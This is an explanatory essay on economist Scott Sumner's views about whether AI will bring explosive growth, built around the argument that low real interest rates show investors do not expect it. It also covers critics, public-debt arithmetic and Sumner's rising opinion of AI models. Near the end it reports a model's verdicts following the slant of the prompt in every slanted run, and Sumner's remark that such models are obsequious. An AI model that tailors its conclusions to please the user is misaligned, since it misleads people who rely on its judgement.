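# Scott Sumner on AI, explosive growth and real interest rates

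## Who Scott Sumner is and how he reasons about markets

Scott Sumner is a retired American monetary economist who doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) will bring explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of at least 30% a year. Rich economies now grow by roughly 2 to 3% a year. He accepts that explosive growth would push interest rates far higher. His newsletter post *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy* (10 May 2026) approvingly describes the economist Basil Halperin's argument that today's unremarkable rates show investors do not expect such growth within the next decade or two.

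That summer he went further, writing in *July 2026 links*, "We will not see double-digit growth in real GDP" (output adjusted for inflation). He gave no date or country, and 10% is a much lower bar than 30%. Sumner's May argument about AI uses a way of reading markets that he had developed over decades of writing about central banks.

### Career and blogs

Sumner grew up in Madison, Wisconsin, studied economics at the university there, and went to Chicago for his doctorate because he admired Milton Friedman. Robert Lucas, best known for the theory of rational expectations, supervised his dissertation on currency hoarding, as Sumner told Tyler Cowen in *Scott Sumner on Monetary Rules, Blooming Late, and the Death of Cinema* (Conversations with Tyler, 27 December 2024). In the interview he called himself a late bloomer. Bentley University in Massachusetts first refused him tenure for lack of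 publications, and he did most of his research after it reversed that decision. His main subject was the role of the gold standard in the Great Depression, according to Econ Journal Watch's *Scott Sumner*.

For that work he read years of the *New York Times* from the 1920s and 1930s to see how people understood events as they happened. He taught at Bentley for 33 years, then spent seven at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. He announced his retirement in September 2022 in The Money Illusion's *Not a workaholic, but persistent*.

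Sumner became a blogger because of a meeting of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) on 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The Fed left its target interest rate at 2%, a decision its chairman, Ben Bernanke, later called a mistake. Sumner wrote in *A long strange trip* (2024) that the meeting "radicalized" him. He started TheMoneyIllusion on 2 February 2009 and closed it with that post in September 2024. He also wrote for EconLog, the blog of the economics website Econlib, from January 2014 until 25 August 2025, according to Econlib's *EconLog Archive*. Since then he has published only in his Substack newsletter, The Pursuit of Happiness.

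Sumner advocates nominal GDP targeting. Nominal GDP is total spending on output at current prices, so its growth is roughly real growth plus inflation. He wants the central bank to keep nominal GDP on a steady path and let the split between real growth and inflation vary. He argues that wages and debts are mostly set in money terms and adjust slowly or not at all, so if total income drops below the path people expected, employers and borrowers cannot meet the same wage bills and repayments.

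Growth in US nominal GDP fell from about 5% a year to minus 3% in the 2008–09 slump. Sumner told Cowen he guessed that if the Fed had held it at 5%, inflation in 2009 would have been no more than 2 or 3%, and real growth perhaps five points higher. Cowen thought output might well have fallen anyway, with inflation nearer 5%. Sumner's best evidence is that Europe, whose central bank kept money tighter, had a worse recession than the United States, even though the mortgage bust was American. The comparison supports his view, but the euro area also went through a government debt crisis that the United States avoided.

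### Markets as forecasters

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that asset prices already reflect available information, which makes it very hard to beat the market reliably. Anyone with good reason to think a price is too low can profit by buying, and that buying raises the price until the opportunity for profit is gone.

In a March 2021 Econlib post, Sumner wrote that economists believe the market consensus is the best forecast of many economic variables, whereas meteorologists would not defer to a betting market on the temperature in 2050. He criticized his fellow economists for telling savers to avoid highly paid fund managers while advising central banks to trust economists' models over market forecasts of inflation. He added that the Fed can create a suitable market where none exists.

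Sumner had put this view briefly in May 2010, in the comments under The Money Illusion's *Never reason from a price change*: "Good economists don't make predictions, they infer market predictions." He was arguing against economists who thought high inflation was close. His evidence was the gap between yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on those whose payments rise with consumer prices, which roughly measures the inflation that traders expect. At the time, it implied barely 1% a year over two years and under 2% over five. His argument about AI likewise uses an expectation inferred from bond yields to challenge a confident group of forecasters. His unqualified prediction of July 2026 departs from the principle he stated in 2010.

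Sumner does not think markets are always right. In The Money Illusion's *Are there any good arguments against the EMH?* he wrote that almost no economic model is precisely true and that the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) should be judged by whether it is useful. Critics point to anomalies, patterns in past prices that a trader could have exploited. Sumner replied that anyone who checks 20 million correlations should expect about a million to look significant by luck. In a 2009 comment at Econlib, he called the 1987 stock market crash perhaps the best argument he had seen against the hypothesis, and said the 2006 housing bubble also looked like inefficiency. He still thought the hypothesis was a good baseline, "especially if all sorts of different markets are pointing" the same way.

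Many readers resisted the efficient market hypothesis. *Maybe Scott should talk about Hayek instead of EMH* (2012), a post on The Market Monetarist, a blog that shared Sumner's monetary views, called it "a very hard sell", above all to people who trade for a living. Part of the difficulty is knowing what would count against it. In the comments at Econlib in April 2020, after the Covid crash, Sumner agreed with a reader that a market's failure to foresee the future perfectly does not refute the hypothesis. Another reader, under *You can't have it both ways* (2016), asked him to define "optimal" forecast. His other posts suggest that a forecast is the best available if nobody has a method that reliably does better. Testing this requires a run of similar cases. Bond traders have decades of practice with inflation and none with growth of 30% a year, so their record gives less reason to trust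 them on AI than on the matters for which Sumner first relied on them.

Sumner does not think better forecasting software weakens the case for markets. He argued at Econlib in May 2024 that traders will use any AI that outperforms them, and that no single AI will be smarter than a market full of people and AIs.

### Reasoning from a price change

Sumner's best-known maxim, from a 2010 post, is "Never reason from a price change." He argued that reasoning should start with what caused the price to change. Oil sold for $147 a barrel in 2008 and for half that a year later, yet people used more of it at the higher price because strong demand had caused that price. The Canadian economist Nick Rowe objected that a firm choosing its own price, or a government capping rents, can sensibly ask what the change will do. Sumner accepted the point and narrowed the rule to equilibrium market prices, which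 are set by supply and demand.

He thinks the mistake does most damage when people reason about interest rates. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a ten-year government bond yields 4.5% and investors expect inflation of 2.4%, the real rate is 2.1%. The natural rate of interest, also called the neutral rate or r-star, is the real rate at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Brookings' *The Hutchins Center Explains* points out that the Fed does not set this rate, which depends on the economy's underlying characteristics. Sumner has complained at Econlib that the word "natural" confuses more than it enlightens, but he relies on the idea. He wrote in *Are we moving toward fiscal dominance?*, another post at TheMoneyIllusion, that the Fed's power comes from "control over the gap between the target rate and the natural rate".

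Interest rates can fall even when money is tight. The Fed cut its target rate from 5.25% in August 2007 to 2% by May 2008, and most economists saw this as stimulus. Sumner argued at Econlib in February 2017 that a weakening economy had pulled rates down, while the Fed had practically stopped adding to the supply of base money (cash and bank reserves). A reader replied that the cuts were still expansionary compared with not cutting. Both claims can be true, because the reader was comparing the cuts with no cuts, while Sumner was comparing policy with what was needed to keep spending stable.

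Suppose the real rate on ten-year bonds rises from 2% to 3%. Investors may now expect faster growth. People who expect to be richer save less today, and firms want to build more, so borrowers bid up interest rates. A rise for this reason is good news, and an AI boom should produce one.

Heavier government borrowing could produce the same rise in rates, because the Treasury would have to offer buyers a better return to sell more bonds, whatever happens to growth. For this reason, Econbrowser's *Where Should the 10 Year Treasury Rate Be?* (2026) uses expected government debt as an input to its forecast.

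The Fed may instead have tightened, which would mean weaker spending ahead rather than a boom. Under Sumner's 2013 rules, reproduced in Information Transfer Economics' *Interest rates and monetary policy* (2013), tighter money usually raises short-term rates but has an unpredictable effect on long-term rates. Other prices help to distinguish tightening from growth. Falling share prices, commodity prices and expected inflation would point to tight money, and rises in them would point to growth.

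Building AI data centres could raise real interest rates moderately even if no one expects explosive growth. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* cites projections that the five largest builders will raise their capital spending from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027, in an economy with about $5.5 trillion of private investment. All else equal, that demand for funds pushes real rates up.

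The argument from low rates is consistent with Sumner's maxim because it starts with a cause. If investors expected explosive growth, real rates would be very high. Real rates are not very high, so investors do not expect explosive growth. A second force could hold rates down and hide the expectation. For example, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Stephen Miran argued as a Fed governor that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pulling the natural rate down strongly. But Halperin estimates that real rates rise about one for one with growth, so 30% growth would raise them by well over 20 percentage points, too much for tariffs to hide. If investors thought such growth was unlikely or far off, rates would rise much less, and other forces could hide the effect.

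### Why look to the bond market

In the interview that Sumner excerpted in May 2026, Halperin gave a practical reason for monetary economists to care about AI's effect on interest rates. If AI raises the natural rate and the central bank doesn't raise its own rate to match, policy becomes too loose and inflation rises. If the bank raises its rate too far, people lose their jobs. New York Fed economists wrote in Liberty Street Economics (2026) that the critical question was whether AI would raise productive capacity once or speed up growth permanently.

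Long-term bonds are the nearest thing to a market in world output in 2040, because their buyers commit money for ten, twenty or thirty years and lose money if they misjudge the economy over that time. Share prices are a less direct guide to growth, because AI companies can become very valuable by taking profits from other firms, with little change in total output. The real interest rate, by contrast, applies to borrowers and savers across the whole economy. The maturity of the bonds also limits how far ahead the forecast extends. Halperin claims only that market prices imply no explosive growth in the next five or ten years, and "maybe even the next 20", and he thinks a rapid acceleration after that is quite possible.

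## Why explosive growth should raise real interest rates, and who disagrees

The argument that Sumner described in May 2026 first appeared in January 2023, when Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chow was then at Stanford, Halperin at MIT and Mazlish at Oxford. They turned the post into an academic paper that November and have revised it since, most recently in June 2026. They define transformative AI as AI that causes either explosive growth or human extinction, and they argue that the prospect of either would raise real interest rates sharply.

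### Why people would save less

Most people prefer to keep their spending steady over time, so they borrow or draw down savings when they expect to be richer later, and save when they expect to be poorer. Economists call this consumption smoothing. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now, and the same is true of someone who expects to be dead by then. If most people expect either outcome, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so the real interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend.

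The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption over the same period. ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future. σ (sigma) measures how much they care about keeping consumption even over time. When σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people once they are twice as rich. When σ is higher, the value of an extra dollar falls faster as they get richer.

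Chow and colleagues count the risk of extinction as part of ρ. Separating out that risk as δ (delta), the yearly probability of extinction, makes the rule approximately r = ρ + δ + σg. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3% with no risk of extinction and about 8% with a risk of 5% a year.

Their main example leaves out extinction. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. In the data they examined, real rates had never gone above 5%. Economists' estimates of σ commonly range from about 0.5 to 5, but even at 0.5, the extra 28 percentage points of growth would add 14 points to the real rate.

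The example assumes that investors know the growth rate with certainty. Chow and colleagues also built a model without that assumption, in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. The yearly chances come from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra: 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. If AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. Otherwise growth stays at 1.8%. In this model the 30-year real rate is 5.9%, against 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Because the model's rate is too high even without AI, they rely on the difference of about three points between the two modelled rates rather than on the level.

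The size of the gap depends mostly on how soon investors expect AI to arrive:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |

Whether AI makes people rich or kills them matters much less. The predicted interest rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that AI's arrival causes extinction goes from zero to 100%.

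A 13-point rise in real interest rates would be obvious, but a half-point rise couldn't be distinguished from the effects of everything else that moves bond yields. The argument is therefore strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI within a decade, but weak evidence against the view that they give it a one-in-ten chance by the 2040s.

Halperin accepts a limit of this kind. In a Macro Musings podcast interview with David Beckworth, recorded on 31 March 2026 and published by the Mercatus Center as *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he called the test a "simple gut check". The 30-year real rate that morning was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He thought that growth of 10% or more would certainly raise rates a lot, but that growth of 5%, though astounding, would be hard to detect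 from rates.

### Growth forecasts and real rates in the data

Economists have struggled to confirm the Ramsey rule, partly because real rates are hard to measure. Most older bonds pay a fixed sum, so researchers have to estimate the inflation that buyers expected, and they usually extrapolate from past inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, measured real rates in two other ways. They collected yields from 14 countries on bonds whose payments rise with inflation, with data starting in 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States. For a larger sample of 89 countries over about 30 years, they subtracted professional forecasters' predictions of inflation over the next ten years from yields on ordinary ten-year bonds. They also adjusted both sets of yields for the risk that a government would default.

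They then compared changes in each country's real rate with changes in the growth that forecasters expected over the next ten years. Their estimates of how much the real rate rose with each percentage point of expected growth ranged from 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. Halperin's later estimate of about one for one, which matches σ = 1 in the example, is at the top of this range. At the average slope, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would still add about 15 points to real rates.

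That calculation extends the relationship far beyond the data, because no country in the sample had a growth forecast anywhere near 30%. Growth forecasts also explained no more than a tenth of the variation in the changes in real rates, so a small rise or fall in rates is weak evidence about growth. And the correlation does not show that growth expectations caused the changes. The 2023 version included a plan to test causation using announcements of new patents, but that work was unfinished.

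In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have also preceded faster growth over the next ten years. The American and British data show the same pattern over 15 and 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies tend to move together, so the charts contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that the June 2026 version of the paper still finds a positive relationship with both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or negative relationship.

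The evidence on extinction risk is indirect because nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues therefore looked at people whose own life expectancy changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment let them expect to live longer. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they cannot show how much a shared risk would change interest rates.

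### Long timelines or mispriced bonds

Chow and colleagues offer two readings of low rates. One is that investors are right and transformative AI is unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years. The other is that investors are wrong, so long-term bonds are overpriced and anyone who knows better can profit. Chow and colleagues lean towards the first reading because they start from the efficient market hypothesis.

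On the second reading, investors could make a great deal of money. Bond prices fall when rates rise, and the average privately held Treasury bond would lose about 4% of its value for each one-point rise. A three-point rise would take 12%, or about $2 trillion, off a market that was worth $17 trillion when they wrote. For bonds with more than ten years left to maturity, they estimated the loss at roughly $1 trillion.

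But an investor who is right about AI may still not profit. Rates may fall before they rise, and a trader who has bet against bonds with borrowed money may have to close the position at a loss. The bet never pays if AI kills everyone suddenly, and if AI makes everyone rich, the winnings may come when the investor needs them least. Chow and colleagues agreed that the trade is risky, but replied that the prospect of sudden extinction is a good reason to avoid it only for people who think markets won't react until the end. Even those people, they added, could borrow now and spend the money, for instance on AI safety research. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5 on average.

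The reply works better as advice to an individual than as an explanation of how the market would correct itself. Few people can borrow large sums at the rate the Treasury pays, and those most worried about AI may not have enough money to move a market that large.

Few bond traders may also have considered the question, and rates will not respond to an acceleration that nobody foresees. Chow and colleagues answered that rates can still respond when ordinary savers are short-sighted, so long as participants in financial markets are not. They cited the first hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, after which the share price of lithium producers rose by 461% while those of companies producing radioactive metals stayed flat, even though the government had not disclosed that the bomb used lithium. But some people already knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows how fast the economy will grow after a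 technology that does not yet exist.

The objection has weakened since 2023. Halperin told Beckworth that people in San Francisco were betting tens of billions of dollars that another industrial revolution was close, so other investors are almost certainly aware of the idea. Bond yields have also changed around the release dates of new AI models, although Andrews and Farboodi found that they fell.

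### The debate on Marginal Revolution

Much of the argument reached other economists through Marginal Revolution, the blog Tyler Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok. Cowen introduced the original post there in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

In a July 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?*, Cowen started with investment instead of saving. In standard models, AI makes capital more productive, firms want more of it, and their borrowing raises real rates. Cowen was "less convinced", because he thought the owners of capital capture little of the gain from truly fundamental inventions, and asked, "Was Gutenberg a billionaire?" He noted that real returns seem to have fallen over the centuries despite bursts of high productivity such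 as the 1920s. He also expected AI to make some prices collapse while others held steady, so inflation would differ from person to person and real rates would become harder to measure.

The Gutenberg point weakens the investment argument for higher rates more than the saving argument. If the gains from AI go to the public rather than to the owners of capital, more people can expect to be richer and so have a reason to save less.

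By March 2024 Cowen expected rates to rise. He wrote in a Bloomberg column, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will strong AI raise or lower interest rates?*, that an AI boom would require enormous spending on chips, data centres and power plants. Cheaper desalination, space launches and drone warfare would add to the demand for investment. He also argued that real rates ought to rise if AI made capital much more productive, a mechanism he had doubted eight months earlier. Cowen called his forecast a "bold prediction" because real rates had been falling for four decades. He expected the rise to last several decades, until wealth from AI had replenished savings and brought rates down again.

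Halperin agrees that investment matters. In the Mercatus Center interview, he said borrowing by AI companies was probably already raising rates, and cited a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (January 2025) presents Nicholas Decker's case for falling rates. Decker argued that growth brings better goods as well as more of them. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If a dollar in 2045 will buy a treatment for a disease that is incurable today, that dollar may be worth more to its owner than a dollar now, even if he is far richer by then. He therefore has a reason to save. On this view, saving might be high and interest rates might fall before AGI arrives.

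The economist Phil Trammell showed in 2023 that new goods can, in theory, keep extra spending valuable however rich people become. Chow and colleagues accept the result, but note that the prospect of extinction would still raise rates. The best reply came from a commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, who said that in the past new goods have slowed the fall in the value of extra spending without reversing it. Chow and colleagues' data support the commenter, since real rates tended to rise with expected growth even in decades that brought the internet and many new medicines. Decker would be right only if AI brought far more novelty for each point of growth than earlier technology did.

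### Unequal gains and the fear of loss

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person, but AI might enrich a few people and leave the rest no better off, with no reason to save less. In 2023 Chow and colleagues replied that the rich have the most influence on asset prices because they own the most assets, and that growth of 30% a year could not happen without benefiting nearly everyone. Halperin has since said on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, that "skyrocketing inequality" is hard to avoid if AI is truly transformative, though everyone might still be better off.

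Caleb Maresca has built a model in which the reply fails. According to the abstract, given in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi attribute the fall to AI shifting wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may miss those gains while their work becomes worth less, so they expect to consume less even as the economy booms. Growth of 11% is well short of explosive, but in the model rapid growth and low rates can coexist without any mistake by investors.

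Ricardo Caballero's explanation relies on wealthy households saving a larger share of their income than others do. If the gains from AI go mainly to them, total saving can rise, which pushes interest rates down. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one is compatible with most people expecting to consume more.

A third possibility is that rates rise first and fall later. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, modelled this in its 2026 annual report. In its scenario of self-reinforcing AI growth, the natural rate of interest rises. In another scenario, automation takes income from workers, who are also customers, until firms no longer find it profitable to automate further. The natural rate then ends up below where it started, but growth also drops below its old trend, so the low rate would not coincide with explosive growth.

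Investors might also expect a boom but fear that it will ruin them. People value an extra dollar most when they are poor, so a small chance of a large loss can outweigh a large chance of a gain. Suppose an investor with the same ρ and σ as in the original example sees a 95% chance that his income will grow by 30% next year and a 5% chance that it will fall by 80%. He would lend at about 3%, the same rate as someone certain of 2% growth. Chow and colleagues tested a milder danger, a 20% chance that growth stops by 2053, and found that it cut the predicted rise in the 30-year rate from about three percentage points to 2.1.

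Low rates alone therefore cannot prove that investors dismiss explosive growth, because they may expect it and fear losing out. Share prices offer a partial check. In Maresca's model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. The BIS reports that this premium has shrunk markedly for the largest American companies since the pandemic, which is evidence against such fear being widespread.

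## What Sumner has said about AI, and what he changed his mind about

In one sentence of his 10 May 2026 post, Sumner dismissed the models in which AI lowers interest rates, writing that he did not find their "assumptions about income distribution" plausible. He did not name the models or give a reason. Maresca's and Caballero's models both fit the description. In each, rates are low because most of the gains from AI go to people who already own a lot.

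Most of the post is quotations from Halperin, and Sumner's own words about the interest-rate argument are mild. He writes that Halperin's model "suggests" very rapid growth would bring much higher rates, and that the absence of such rates "is taken as evidence" of what investors expect. He is more clearly approving in the rest of the post, where he calls Halperin his "favorite young macroeconomist" and credits him with "excellent intuition" about which models are plausible. Halperin's remark that markets are "pretty good at predicting the future" is close to what Sumner has argued for years.

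An earlier Substack post suggests why Sumner might expect the gains to spread. In a passage quoted in The Glittering Eye's *Worrying About the Wrong Things*, he complained that people argue too much about who will profit from AI and too little about what it will do to output. He wrote that average people can live much better only if the economy produces much more, which takes more automation. In 1955 the United States had about 300,000 telephone operators, many of them single women. Automatic switching removed those jobs, but restaurants were growing fast and needed waitresses. If AI has the same effect, most people can expect to be richer, which gives them the reason to save less that the Ramsey rule assumes.

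The operators could change jobs because no machine could wait on tables. AI that could do most kinds of work might leave far fewer jobs to move to. The historical example is also questionable. The Glittering Eye found no easy way to confirm it, and reported that operators earned $1.46 an hour in 1960, while most waitresses earned the $1.00 minimum wage plus tips. Output may have risen while some of the women who moved took a pay cut.

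### The public debt

In the May post Sumner also wrote that he "once held" the view that AI might solve America's public debt problem. He did not say when or how confidently he held it, or when he gave it up. He called Halperin's case against it one of the interview's "great observations".

The hope rests on simple arithmetic. Economists usually measure a government's debt as a share of GDP, and faster growth raises GDP and tax revenue together. Halperin's answer was that faster growth also raises the interest rate on new debt. Treasury bonds have an average maturity of about six years, so the government would soon have to replace its cheap old debt with expensive new debt. After that, the debt burden depends on the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate:

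next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

Here r is the average interest rate on the whole debt, g is the growth rate of GDP, and the primary deficit is the budget deficit before interest payments, as a share of GDP.

If a government owes 100% of GDP, has no primary deficit and pays 2% interest while its economy grows by 2%, its ratio of debt to GDP stays at 100%. If growth and the interest rate on new debt then both jump to 5%, and the government refinances a sixth of its debt each year, the average rate it pays rises by half a percentage point a year. It still pays 2% in the first year, and the ratio falls to 97.1%. It pays 2.5% in the second year, and the ratio falls to 94.8%. By the end of the sixth year the ratio is about 90%. After that the government pays 5% on all its debt, so the ratio stops falling because interest adds to the debt as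 fast as growth adds to GDP.

Faster growth has therefore cut the debt once, by about ten percentage points of GDP, at the expense of people who bought bonds paying 2% before the boom. A government with a primary deficit of 3% of GDP would use up that gain in a little over three years. It could do better if politicians chose to let tax revenue grow faster than spending.

The result depends on how far interest rates rise, and when:

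| Interest rate on new debt when growth rises from 2% to 5% | Debt ratio after 6 years | Debt ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% | 84% | 56% |
| Rises to 3.5%, half as much as growth | 87% | 71% |
| Rises to 5%, as much as growth | 90% | 90% |
| Rises to 5% three years before growth does | 99% | 99% |

Sumner's old view would be right if rates stayed at 2%. Halperin's claim that AI is "not a magic solution" assumes that rates rise as much as growth. But the 2023 version of his paper with Chow and Mazlish found that rates rose by only about half a point on average for each point of growth. If that held, the ratio would keep falling for decades. The case against Sumner's old view is therefore weaker than his brief retraction implies.

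The last row matters because the interest-rate argument assumes that investors expect a boom. If they do, the government starts paying higher interest before its revenue grows, and nearly all of the gain disappears. The row exaggerates this effect, since a bond that matures before the boom would not need to pay the full 5%.

Explosive growth would reduce the ratio of debt to GDP if it surprised bond investors. Suppose growth jumps from 2% to 30% and the rate on new debt rises by the same 28 percentage points. GDP more than quadruples in six years while much of the old debt still pays 2%, and the ratio falls below 50%. AI would then come close to solving the debt problem, but Sumner does not expect such growth.

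Sumner rejects the models with lower rates, which fits his change of mind about debt. With the 11% growth and near-zero safe rates in Maresca's model, a government's debt ratio would halve in about seven years if it ran no primary deficit. Anyone who believed that model would have good reason to keep the hope about debt that Sumner gave up.

### Growth

Sumner's comments on growth became more definite over time. In December 2024, he wrote at Econlib that technology had been advancing for more than a century and "the pace of productivity growth is not accelerating". He was disputing an AI's claim that technological change had made inflation harder to predict, and he made no forecast about AI.

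Sumner gave his general reason for expecting growth to stay ordinary in *The world is bigger than you can imagine* (4 June 2026). He argued that people underestimate how large and varied an economy is, and so overestimate what any one change can do to it. Home construction collapsed in 2007, yet the American economy kept growing, because homebuilding had been only 6% of GDP even at its peak. He also quoted *The Economist*, which had expected tariffs and a halt to immigration to do obvious damage. The magazine later estimated that they had reduced growth by a little over half a percentage point, a loss that an AI boom and other forces had hidden. Sumner concluded that the best forecast is usually more of the same.

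He applied this to AI in the July links post, where he also predicted that growth would not reach double digits. He wrote that productivity could explode in sectors like software while growing slowly in "vast sectors of the economy". In the same passage, he predicted that in 50 years people would have a vast number of jobs that nobody can imagine now, just as farmers in the 1890s could not have imagined pet psychologists.

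The arithmetic supports him as long as AI transforms only part of the economy. If a sector that makes up 5% of GDP grows by 50% a year and everything else grows by 2%, total growth is 4.4%. For total growth to reach 10%, the fast sector would have to make up a sixth of GDP. It may never get that large, because its products become cheap and people spend the savings on things that are still expensive, such as nursing care and housing. Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease.

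But Sumner allows for exceptions in his June post. He thinks people underestimate monetary shocks, because they affect every market at once, and he names Covid as another shock that moved the whole economy. AGI would resemble these shocks more than a housing slump, since intellectual work is part of nearly every industry. If robots could also do most physical work, few sectors would still grow slowly. Sumner's argument works against people who expect better software to produce explosive growth. But it depends on large parts of the economy staying out of AI's reach, and people who expect AI to replace most human labour dispute that.

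His own examples also show that broad changes can raise growth a great deal. The June post lists West Germany after it ended price controls in 1948, China after it improved rural property rights from 1979, and India after its deregulation in 1991. China's economy later grew by more than 10% in several years. It did so by adopting technology that richer countries already had, which countries at the frontier cannot do. The list is therefore only weak evidence against his prediction, which he presumably meant for rich economies.

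The prediction also goes beyond the bond-market argument, because it has no time limit and Halperin extends that argument to 20 years at most. But Sumner did not mean that AI was unimportant, and later in the July post he wrote that it might make the world change even faster over the next 11 years than it had over the last 11.

### AGI and extinction

Sumner has written much more tentatively about AGI and human survival. In an August 2023 Econlib post, mostly about economic forecasting, he recommended a debate on AI risk between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. He did not take a side, but he called it the best discussion of AI safety he had seen at his own level, and added that most of what he read about AI was either too hard for him or too elementary.

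Sumner made his main statement on extinction at TheMoneyIllusion in June 2024, after a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he attended a meetup called LessOnline. He wrote that many of the AI people he met felt the present world would soon give way to a better one or to human extinction, though he warned that they might not be typical of the field. The public's worry that machines will take every job and leave everyone living on a government income seemed cheerful to him by comparison, because the world at least survives. He also noticed that people who were optimistic about AI's abilities were often pessimistic about its results, "as if humanity's best hope" was that the enthusiasts had overestimated AGI.

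Sumner did not endorse the fears about AI. He wrote of people who put the chance of catastrophe uncomfortably high, "I'm not saying they are right", and later, "I'm not saying AI will be the end of the world." Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the American government was ignoring the implications of AI for national security. Sumner wrote that he did not know how seriously to take those concerns.

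He did not dismiss these views because he found the people who held them smarter and more rational than average. He recalled the advice that a poker player who cannot spot the mark at the table is the mark, and joked that he had spent a few days among geniuses without spotting the one who was clueless about AI. He then asked whether people living near Oak Ridge or Alamogordo in 1945 had any idea what the scientists there were building.

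The comparison with the atomic bomb shows that experts can know something momentous that the public does not, but not that they do in this case, because people remember secret projects that succeeded more than confident predictions that failed. Sumner's deference to experts here is also in tension with his usual preference for market prices over expert opinion. Low real rates are evidence against a high risk of extinction as well as against explosive growth, but Sumner mentioned only growth when he summarized the argument in May 2026.

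Writing about AI safety in July 2026, Sumner doubted that philosophers and theologians could make AI systems more ethical. He thinks people became more ethical through novels, films and other storytelling, and that AI systems can only become ethical the same way. He conceded that this may fail because AI systems lack the emotions through which people absorb such lessons, but called it "probably our only hope". He does not discuss extinction in his 2026 posts on growth, interest rates and particular AI models.

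### His rising opinion of AI models

Sumner changed his mind about what AI models can do. In May 2024, a reader commented on his Econlib post that no coming breakthrough in AI could handle monetary policy, and that language models solve problems outside language only by parroting human experts. Sumner replied that this had been his impression too. In the post, he wrote that AI was "very far" from being able to judge whether a policy such as the death penalty makes society better off, and might never be able to.

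That December he tested a small, cheap OpenAI model with a question based on his maxim about price changes. He asked what happens to the amounts of oil produced and consumed if the price rises and the market stays in equilibrium. The right answer depends on why the price rose. The model's answer was that consumption falls and production rises, although in equilibrium the two must be equal. Readers then tried o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, which gave the correct answer, and Sumner updated the Econlib post to say so.

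He still thought that o1 was "not a good economist". His evidence was an essay it had written for Tyler Cowen on why inflation is hard to predict. The essay listed changes in the velocity of money among the causes of an unstable relationship between money and spending. Velocity is total spending divided by the money supply, so the essay listed the unstable relationship as one of its own causes. It also failed to mention that central banks now pay interest on bank reserves, which Sumner considered essential. He acknowledged that a superintelligence might one day mock his writing in the same way.

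One of his regular readers, Vaidas Urba, pointed out that Cowen's prompt had asked for an essay with a fixed conclusion. He instead asked o1 to act as a discussant at a seminar on market monetarism, the school of thought Sumner helped found, and to give the five best arguments on each side and a verdict. Sumner said that he could do much better himself, but that the answer was better than what many economics students would write. He also thought AI was still "a long way away" from being able to explain his position to another economist.

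Nineteen months later Urba gave almost the same instructions to Fable, a model made by Anthropic, this time asking whether market monetarist policies would have done more to limit the 2008 recession than those of a rival school. Sumner had compared the earlier answer with the work of students. In *The empire strikes back*, Sumner (2026) judged the new one "better than what you'd get from most economists" and said that none of it was dumb. Two weeks later, in *Not just a cheap date*, Sumner (2026) wrote that he was "increasingly impressed by its intelligence" and that it occasionally defended his points better than he could.

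The test was informal, and flattery may have affected it. Sumner called language models "somewhat obsequious". According to Fable's output, which he reprinted, the verdict favoured the prompt's side in all four runs where the prompt was slanted towards one school or the other. Its verdicts are therefore weak evidence of who is right, although its arguments could still be good. *The empire strikes back*, *Not just a cheap date* and the July links post also carried advertisements from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI labs.

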